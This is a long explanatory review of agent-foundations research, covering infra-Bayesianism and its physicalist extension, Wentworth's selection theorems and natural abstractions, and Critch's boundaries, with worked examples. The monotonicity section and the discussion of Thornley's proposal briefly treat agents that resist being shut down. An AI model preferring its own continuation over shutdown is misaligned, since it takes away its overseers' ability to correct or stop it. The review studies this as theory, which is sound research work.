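There is much less evidence that the theory is useful in practice. *Factored Space Models* contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments, and Mayer uses structural independence to find a causal direction only in a toy setting. The link to agency had not advanced much either. Shah noted in his summary of the original work that nobody had yet carried out the applications that motivated it, beyond a few examples of causal inference. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues still wrote that the theory "may" help with the study of agents.

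## Proofs, performance bounds and a first simulation: infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism deals with agents more directly than factored sets do. It aims to replace the guarantees that a Bayesian agent loses without realizability.

Kosoy gave an example of that loss in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An agent sees a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits do something it has no hypothesis for. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because each of its hypotheses has to predict every bit, and bad forecasts of the odd bits count against good forecasts of the even ones.

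Suppose every bit is 1. Hypothesis A gives each even bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 and each odd bit a 0.1 chance, while hypothesis B gives every bit a 0.5 chance. Each pair of bits then has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under A and 0.25 under B. After ten pairs, an agent that started with equal confidence in both hypotheses will favour B by more than 27,000 to 1, even though A predicts the even bits much better.

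In August 2020, Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, proposed a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They let a hypothesis describe the even bits and leave the odd bits open. Such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits behave as described. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It values each plan by the expected reward under the worst distribution for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest value. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least that much reward. Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". Most real environments are not opponents, so the agent will usually do better than its guarantee.

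Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.4, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with a probability that the agent knows only to be between 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range values the risky option at 0.55 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian values it at its lowest possible expected reward, 0.3, and takes the safe option. If the probability is really 0.8, the infra-Bayesian gets 0.4 less per round on average than the Bayesian. Nothing in the problem supports the Bayesian's prior, but the infra-Bayesian's choice depends on a preference for guarantees that not everyone shares.

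### Keeping later choices consistent with the plan

A set of distributions is not enough once the agent starts to observe things. If it updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, it loses track of how well each one predicted the observation, and of how much reward each one offered in the cases that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a weight λ and an offset b to each distribution μ. They call the pair (λμ, b) an a-measure, and its value for a reward function f is

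λE[f] + b,

where E[f] is the average of f under μ. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions, and its value is the lowest value of any member.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who turned the theory into a working program, write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1−L)g)).

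L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, so μL keeps only the observed branch. The function g gives the agent's return over a whole history, and μ((1−L)g) is the part of the expected return from the branches now ruled out. The update adds that part to b. If λ is 1 and the unobserved branch had probability 0.5 and an average return of 0.6, b rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1, which does not change the ranking of its options.

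With a single distribution, the offset would make no difference, because it adds the same amount to every option. In a set, each member has its own offset, so the offsets can change which member is worst.

Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" either way, which is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the correct side would be worth 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

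Now the coin lands heads. An agent that ignored the tails branch would see two options that each earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and it would have no reason to stick to its plan. With the offsets, it remembers that the tails branch was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second:

| After heads, the agent says | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
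|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

So the agent says "tails", as planned. The drawback is that it has to work out what it would have earned in situations that never arose. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form. Kosoy and Appel added the a-measures and connected the rule to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

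### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. This is awkward for ordinary learning theory, in which the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy, meaning what the agent would do in each situation.

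For Newcomb's problem, Kosoy and Appel give the agent a set of environments, one for each possible prediction. They add a fictional rule that an agent who defies the prediction reaches "Nirvana", a state of very high or infinite reward, so an environment with a wrong prediction is never the worst case. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. Appel later wrote that the rule had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics.

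Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) applies the theory to agents that face such problems repeatedly, including the earlier case of the predictor and the coin toss. The sequence ends with a theorem linking good performance in the infra-Bayesian model to good performance in the original problem. The theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that nothing depends on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of happening.

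### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

All of this still places the agent outside its environment. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel tried to change that with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction, in which an agent learns about the world while treating itself as a physical part of it.

An agent outside the world needs hypotheses that predict its own observations. The laws of physics alone don't predict what its camera will record, so each hypothesis also needs a "bridge rule" that translates the physical state into pixels. Bridge rules are long and messy, and the agent's prior favours short hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel argued that learning a rule by acting can take far more mistakes than the rule's length suggests, even if an ideal Bayesian needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to learn a thousand-bit rule. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the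 right n-bit password may need on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.

Bridge rules also distort the agent's judgment of which hypotheses are simple. In Kosoy's example, a towel is thrown over the agent's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a simple event in terms of the agent's observations, so adding that the laws of physics change whenever this happens makes a hypothesis only slightly more complex. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because a towel over one camera is a complicated physical event with no special importance.

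A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state and about what every program would output, and it has no bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel write Φ for the set of possible physical states and Γ for the set of possible "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program. The agent is uncertain which member of Γ is the real one because it cannot run every program. Its own source code is one of those programs, so it can search a hypothetical universe for places where that code is running and expect to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

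This requires a way to tell which programs a universe is running, which Kosoy and Appel provide with the bridge transform. The transform takes a belief Θ about Γ and Φ and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, x is a physical state, and α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts cannot distinguish from y. The universe is running a program if the program's output is the same throughout α, and need not be running it otherwise.

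Both beliefs are sets of weightings, each with a total weight of at most 1. A weighting of triples belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace every y with s(y). Delete the weight wherever s(y) is not in α, then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The second condition means that changing a program's output in any way that fits the physical facts does not contradict the original belief.

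Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent assigns no probabilities to the output. A lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for on and 0.1 for off). One of Kosoy and Appel's theorems implies that the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the limit would be 1. The transform can never rule out that a program is running, since a closer look at the world might reveal traces of it.

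The transform is useless with ordinary probability. Suppose the agent's belief is a single distribution that gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each. Changing every 1 to 0 gives 0 a probability of 1, which contradicts the belief. A full weighting in which the program is not running therefore fails the second condition, and more or less every program counts as running, even one with no connection to the physical world. If the belief is instead the set of all distributions over 0 and 1, the changed distribution is still in the set.

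Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform always exists when Γ and Φ are finite, and that ignoring α recovers the original belief. They also proved that, for a broad class of environments with a clear boundary around the agent, the physicalist theory assigns policies the same values as the earlier theory. These theorems show that the definitions behave sensibly, but not that a physicalist agent learns faster, which was one of the main reasons to get rid of bridge rules.

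### The monotonicity principle

The main objection to physicalism arises because the transform cannot rule programs out. An agent that plans for the worst must already assume that the universe is running any extra program that would be bad to run. So the agent can never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations to one that runs the same computations and more. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

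Kosoy illustrated it for a puzzled reader with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe might run the agent's code on neither experience, on one of them or on both. Writing L for the agent's loss, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

The agent may prefer the red room to the green one, but it cannot prefer nonexistence to being in the green room, or prefer having only the red experience to having both. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never harmful, which makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. For an unselfish agent, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, though many people think some worlds would be.

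When the reader asked how the theory could then describe humans, Kosoy replied that she did not know, but listed some possibilities. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be wrong. An agent that can never be certain death is the end might rank death above the very worst outcomes. The last possibility was to accept the principle despite its strangeness. She and Appel had considered a technical repair, but it broke the rule that a more detailed description of the world should give more information about which programs are running.

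They also argued that the principle might do little harm, because an AI following it would go wrong mostly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse. They admitted they could have overlooked other failures.

About a year later, Kosoy reviewed the work herself. She had found no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones, and every answer she knew to the monotonicity objection still required accepting something philosophically strange. Physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction. It had also led her to PreDCA, a proposal in which an AI identifies the agents that brought it into existence, infers what they value and helps them. She considered it the most promising route to alignment she knew of. PreDCA shows what physicalism might be used for, but it is informal and gives no independent reason to believe the theory.

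Few readers could judge the theory. Commenters on the physicalism post who wanted to understand it complained of a wall of mathematics for which they had no intuition, and asked for an explanation with almost no mathematics. Kosoy and Appel's introduction links to attempts by others to help, including a "very non-technical explanation" from April 2023 and a $500 contest, held in March 2023, to explain the theory in the language of game theory. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start with Gelb's sequence instead of their own introduction, whose notation is obsolete. Gelb's sequence begins with the motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning, then moves to plain sets of distributions, and leaves the more general objects to the fifth and last part.

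### Performance bounds and a simulation

The bounds and experiments published between 2024 and 2026 concern infra-Bayesian learning with a fixed boundary between agent and environment. None uses the bridge transform, so they do not support physicalism. They belong to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to derive mathematical guarantees for aligned AI from the theory of how agents learn.

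Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees an outcome. Each arm has a fixed set of possible outcome distributions. The agent does not know this set, and an opponent picks a distribution from it each round. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights daily. The average number of trips from a neighbourhood is stable, but their split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best worst-case reward it could have secured had it known the sets.

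Her algorithm keeps the hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the best worst case, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes rule out more hypotheses. She proved that its regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't assume realizability in its usual form, but one of the agent's partial hypotheses still has to be true. The hypotheses must also have a particular linear structure. If they contain only inequalities, such as a minimum chance of winning, and the agent sees only its rewards, the bounds are often poor. An agent can easily choose well given one range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.8, but may struggle to learn which range is right.

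Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, presented at a leading learning theory conference, covered a much wider class of problems. They defined a measure of how much reward an agent must give up while it cannot yet tell its hypotheses apart. How fast this measure shrinks as the agent's estimates improve largely determines whether any algorithm can keep regret within some power of time below 1. For linear bandits, their bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis space, while the earlier bound grew with its square. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, repeated for T episodes, they bounded regret by H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the new bound grows faster with the number of states. They did not show that their algorithms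 run in reasonable time.

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. With a single a-measure, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly on four simple bandits, as the theory predicts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 and $10 in the boxes, it took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this problem.

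They also gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it beat had priors concentrated on extreme cases, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

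The most informative experiment had a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking arm also had a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agent had a prior, which was sometimes badly wrong. These are the median regrets for the Bayesian agent that always took the option it currently rated highest:

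| Worlds that were risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Infra-Bayesian regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Caution helped a great deal when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, but made things much worse when most worlds were safe and the prior was right. The second row also makes the infra-Bayesian agent look better than it should. An agent lost 9.6 on average each time it pulled the trapped arm in a risky world, and 0.4 each time it avoided the better arm in a safe one. A Bayesian that knew which arm looked better would therefore avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 0.4/(9.6 + 0.4), or 4%. A prior of 10% would also have been badly wrong, but probably high enough to avoid most of the loss.

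In October, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) returned to the question of computing time in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. For linear bandits whose arms and outcomes each form a ball, they found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. They had mostly proved a regret bound of T^(2/3) when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors.

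Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. In another case Kosoy and Pathak constructed, finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the true hypothesis, but learning to act well is still hard. They left open whether their methods could yield efficient algorithms for the broader problems Appel and Kosoy studied in 2025.

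## Partial theorems and proposed definitions: Wentworth and Critch

Kosoy and Appel chose a mathematical form for an agent's beliefs and proved what follows from it. Wentworth asked what form goals and beliefs take in agents that actually arise, including people and trained neural networks. Critch asked what separates one living system from another. Wentworth and Critch proved less than Kosoy or Garrabrant did, and much of their work consists of definitions and conjectures.

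### Selection theorems

In September 2021 Wentworth asked what kind of data structure a goal is. The usual answer is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, but an agent might have several utility functions or something else. It is also unclear whether the function should apply to states of the world, whole histories, or concepts that exist only in the agent's model of the world. He asked similar questions about world models.

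Wentworth planned to study what selection favours. Evolution, the training of neural networks and competition between firms all keep some designs and discard others, so we could learn something about the agents that exist from a theorem about which designs win. The theorem need not mention selection. According to LessWrong's page on *Selection Theorems* (2022), it may only show that every strategy without a certain structure does worse than some other strategy.

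The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) describes a cleaning robot with a similar flaw, which wants polish on the floor but wants it removed once it is there. The theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

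A common assumption is that an agent can rank any two outcomes. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described an agent that cannot. It prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best, but it will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Nobody can exploit this agent, because it never trades in a circle. Yet no single utility function describes it. If one topping had a higher utility, the agent would give up the other for it, and if the utilities were equal, a tiny bonus would make it swap.

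Two utility functions describe the agent exactly if each has a veto:

| Pizza | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The agent moves to a new pizza only if neither number falls. With finitely many outcomes, such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. Wentworth only conjectured that the result extends to choices under uncertainty.

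He later doubted that such committees last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members would tend to make deals that fill the gaps in their preferences. Suppose two trades are equally likely to come up. The first gives one member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. If the members veto both trades, they gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. They then act like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities. Wentworth took up the question because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI easier to shut down. The argument assumes that the members can foresee the trades and commit to a deal, so it does not rule out Thornley's proposal for every design.

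Wentworth's main theorem about world models repairs a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objected that their definition of a model is so weak that a device that copies its input can qualify. In his version, the Gooder Regulator theorem, an agent sees some data, stores a summary, and later receives more data that determine which problem it faces.

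Suppose the agent reads a barometer today, and tomorrow someone will offer it a bet on rain at a price it does not yet know. One reading implies a 60% chance of rain and another implies 70%. If the bet costs 65 cents and pays a dollar, the agent should refuse after the first reading and accept after the second, so its memory has to distinguish them. If two readings both imply 60%, a memory that stores as little as possible will treat them as the same. The contents of memory therefore match the agent's probabilities one to one, and in this sense the agent has a model. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that it stores as little as possible, and that for any two different beliefs, some later problem has different best answers. It does not determine how the memory encodes beliefs, so an engineer who inspected the memory might not recognise a model.

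These assumptions are strong. Coherence theorems typically need something like money, and many also ignore internal states that change with the agent's choices. *Understanding Selection Theorems* says that, as they stand, the theorems do not apply directly to real-world agents. When a reader asked for a practical example of a generalization of the good regulator theorem (2025), its author answered that it was a toy model. Few people took up the programme at first. A LessWrong reviewer who valued it had seen little research on it in the couple of years after Wentworth proposed it.

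"Agent" may also be the wrong category. A lookup table that lists the right action for every situation would behave like an agent without containing anything recognisable as a goal. Whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure remains an open question in Wentworth's programme. One commenter asked why he could not model people's beliefs as probabilities for one purpose and as propositions for another. Wentworth replied that the choice is not arbitrary, because a description that does not fit the system will mislead. For example, if a forecast has two peaks far apart, a single best estimate hides both.

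Researchers at Google DeepMind then proved much stronger results about world models. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent which copes with enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar theorem for an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. They recover the model from the agent's choices alone. To find out how often an action leads to a given result, they ask the agent to try the action many times and to commit beforehand to one of two targets, "at most k successes" or "more than k". A competent agent picks the more likely target, so they can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches targets.

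Let p be the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate results need not have learned these probabilities. In a small simulated environment, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from an agent that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover.

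Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions. Oddly, the new theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The test goals refer to the true state, so the agent may reach a goal without knowing it. After its first choice, it can do no better than act at random until the goal is met.

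*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which cites Wentworth's programme, avoids this by testing the agent on bets about its future observations. If the agent does well on average, its memory must keep the distinctions on which those bets depend. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers environments that look the same at some point but call for different actions there. It proves that a near-optimal agent must reach that point with different memories.

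These theorems answer Wentworth's question about world models for a broad class of agents. They provide little information about what a goal is, because the researchers define the goals themselves and then test the agent on them. Wentworth had mainly hoped to learn what kind of thing human values are.

### Natural abstractions

An AI could have an accurate world model and still divide the world into concepts that people do not share. That would make it hard to tell the AI what to value, or to check what it was thinking about. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the AI's concepts will mostly match people's. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture nearly everything that matters to someone across the room. Wentworth conjectured that most physical systems have such short summaries, that many kinds of learner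 arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that people's everyday concepts are among them.

His "telephone theorem" of August 2021, named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line, concerns the first part. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, information about the start can never increase from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth proved that in the limit, the only information left is what each step passes on perfectly.

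Suppose each child passes on two bits, always copying the first correctly but getting the second wrong 10% of the time. After n steps, the second bit matches the original with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8ⁿ. After 20 steps that is 50.6%, barely better than guessing, while the first bit is still correct. In physics, conserved quantities such as energy are like the first bit.

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme. They objected that the theorems did not establish the hypothesis, because they do not address which summaries a learner will use. The results also held only in an infinite limit, with no bound on the error in a real system. The reviewers wanted more experiments, more precise writing and a clearer account of how the work would help with alignment.

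In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell answered the objection about limits by introducing natural latents, which they define for finite systems. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of each other and can be recovered from any large enough subset of the parts.

When a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times, the early flips help to predict later ones because they carry information about the bias. Given the bias, the flips are independent. Either half of the flips is also enough to estimate the bias. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, an estimate from 500 flips will typically be off by about two percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent of the two halves, but not of the individual flips, because a single flip gives very little information about it.

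The main theorem gives conditions under which one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose two parts of a system are independent given Alice's variable A, and Bob can work out his variable B from either part alone. Bob's two calculations of B are then also independent given A. But they always give the same answer, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. B is therefore fixed once A is known, which means that B is a function of A. If A and B are both natural latents, each determines the other.

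In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell proved versions of this theorem that tolerate small errors. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. In August 2025 they posted a proof of a related approximation result, but within about two months Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the result was wrong. Lorell then proved a version that uses a different measure of error.

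The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the system and that a natural latent exists. Often no natural latent exists. For example, if two fair bits agree 90% of the time, no varying quantity can be determined with certainty from the first bit alone and also from the second alone, so the pair has no exact natural latent. The claim that everyday concepts such as "tree" are natural latents is still a conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues' factored space models offer another account of abstraction.

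Nayebi's theorems give the second part of the hypothesis some support. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember no unnecessary distinctions, they must draw the same distinctions, though they may label them differently. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. The convergence comes from the shared tasks, so agents with different tasks may draw different distinctions.

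In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues also compared trained neural networks directly, checking whether different networks treat the same items as close neighbours. Vision networks that performed better resembled each other more, and better language models resembled vision networks more, even though the language models had learned from text. But the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

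In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues converted one text model's numerical codes for passages into another model's codes, without using any matched examples. This would be very hard if the two models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the networks still matched in which items they placed near each other. All these networks learned from data that people had produced, so even strong similarity between them would not show that a very different learner would form the same concepts.

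### Boundaries

Critch began by arguing, in July 2022, that utility theory and game theory lack the concept of a boundary, the layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. In his *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), he set out to connect this gap to problems in AI alignment and to the risk of human extinction.

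He first applied the idea to bargaining. John Nash's solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback, which is what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and each would get $20 without a deal. Nash's solution gives them $50 each. If the first person can reduce the second's fallback to zero by threatening to rob them, the first gets $60.

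The solution treats the fallback as fixed, but the threat changes it. Nash discussed this difficulty in 1953. Critch argued that a fixed fallback makes sense only if something protects it from the negotiation, such as a home each person can safely return to. He suggested using existing boundaries to decide which fallback counts, but this was a research idea, and he did not derive a new bargaining solution from it.

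Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Critch was ignoring a lot of earlier work. Biologists had long studied how living things maintain themselves, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators had published dozens, perhaps hundreds, of papers on the importance of boundaries. Critch agreed about the references but replied that these ideas had not adequately reached economics and game theory. He had meant that the concept was missing from those fields, not "missing from the mind of all of humanity". Kulveit's objection weakens Critch's claim to novelty but not his argument about bargaining.

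Critch gave a formal definition that autumn in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world into the system's interior V, its environment E, and a boundary made up of an active part A and a passive part P. The active part carries influence outward, as a muscle does, and the passive part carries influence inward, as an eye does. A and P form an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. Critch calls the blanket "directed" because it separates the two directions of influence.

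Two quantities measure how far a real system falls short of a perfect boundary. With primes for the next moment and I for mutual information, they are

- infiltration: I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P);
- exfiltration: I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state and passive boundary already provide. Suppose the weather outside a house turns hot or cold at random each minute. If the weather affects the indoor temperature only through a sensor that controls the heating, infiltration is zero. If air comes in through a gap in the wall, so that the indoor temperature always matches the weather a minute earlier, infiltration is one bit per minute. Exfiltration measures leakage in the other direction. Critch averages each quantity over time or takes its maximum.

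He also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. A decision rule predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P, without using the environment. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The system survives as long as its choices keep the rule roughly accurate.

This lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA do not violate each other's boundaries if each opens according to its own decision rule. He conjectured that groups of living systems tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries, because they can recognise boundaries without knowing one another's particular preferences. He thought a theorem along these lines could be proved, but labelled the idea speculation.

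After his second draft, Critch found nearly the same division into four parts in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He rejected their further assumption that living things minimise free energy, a quantity related to surprise. He argued that many organisms settle for what is good enough and do not optimise anything.

Garrabrant called *«Boundaries», Part 3a* his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, but he doubted that a boundary splits neatly into active and passive parts. Another reader pointed out that a baby starts inside its mother and gradually acquires its own boundaries, which is hard to fit into a theory that takes boundaries as given.

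A more technical objection is that infiltration depends on which histories of the world are likely. If the weather never changed, the house with a gap in its wall would also score zero. A reader who had tried to build on the measure concluded that a definition should cover what would happen if someone intervened, not only what usually happens.

In November 2023 Demski posted an argument by Sam Eisenstat against using Markov blankets to define boundaries. If each variable in a causal graph describes a small region of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. A grasshopper might jump left or right, and no fixed set matches its boundary in both cases. Wentworth answered that one can define blankets by statistical independence, without tying them to particular nodes of the graph. Demski then withdrew his endorsement of the argument, though Wentworth did not claim a full treatment of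 moving objects.

In December 2022, Critch applied the idea of boundaries to eight alignment problems, including how to contain an AI and how to build one that accepts correction. Other writers mostly explained or collected his work, as in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023). Dalrymple, who had the most ambitious use for boundaries, hoped that rules against violating them could serve as a minimal morality precise enough for engineers to check an AI's plans against. That would require a way to find people's boundaries in a realistic model of the world, which Critch's definition does not provide.
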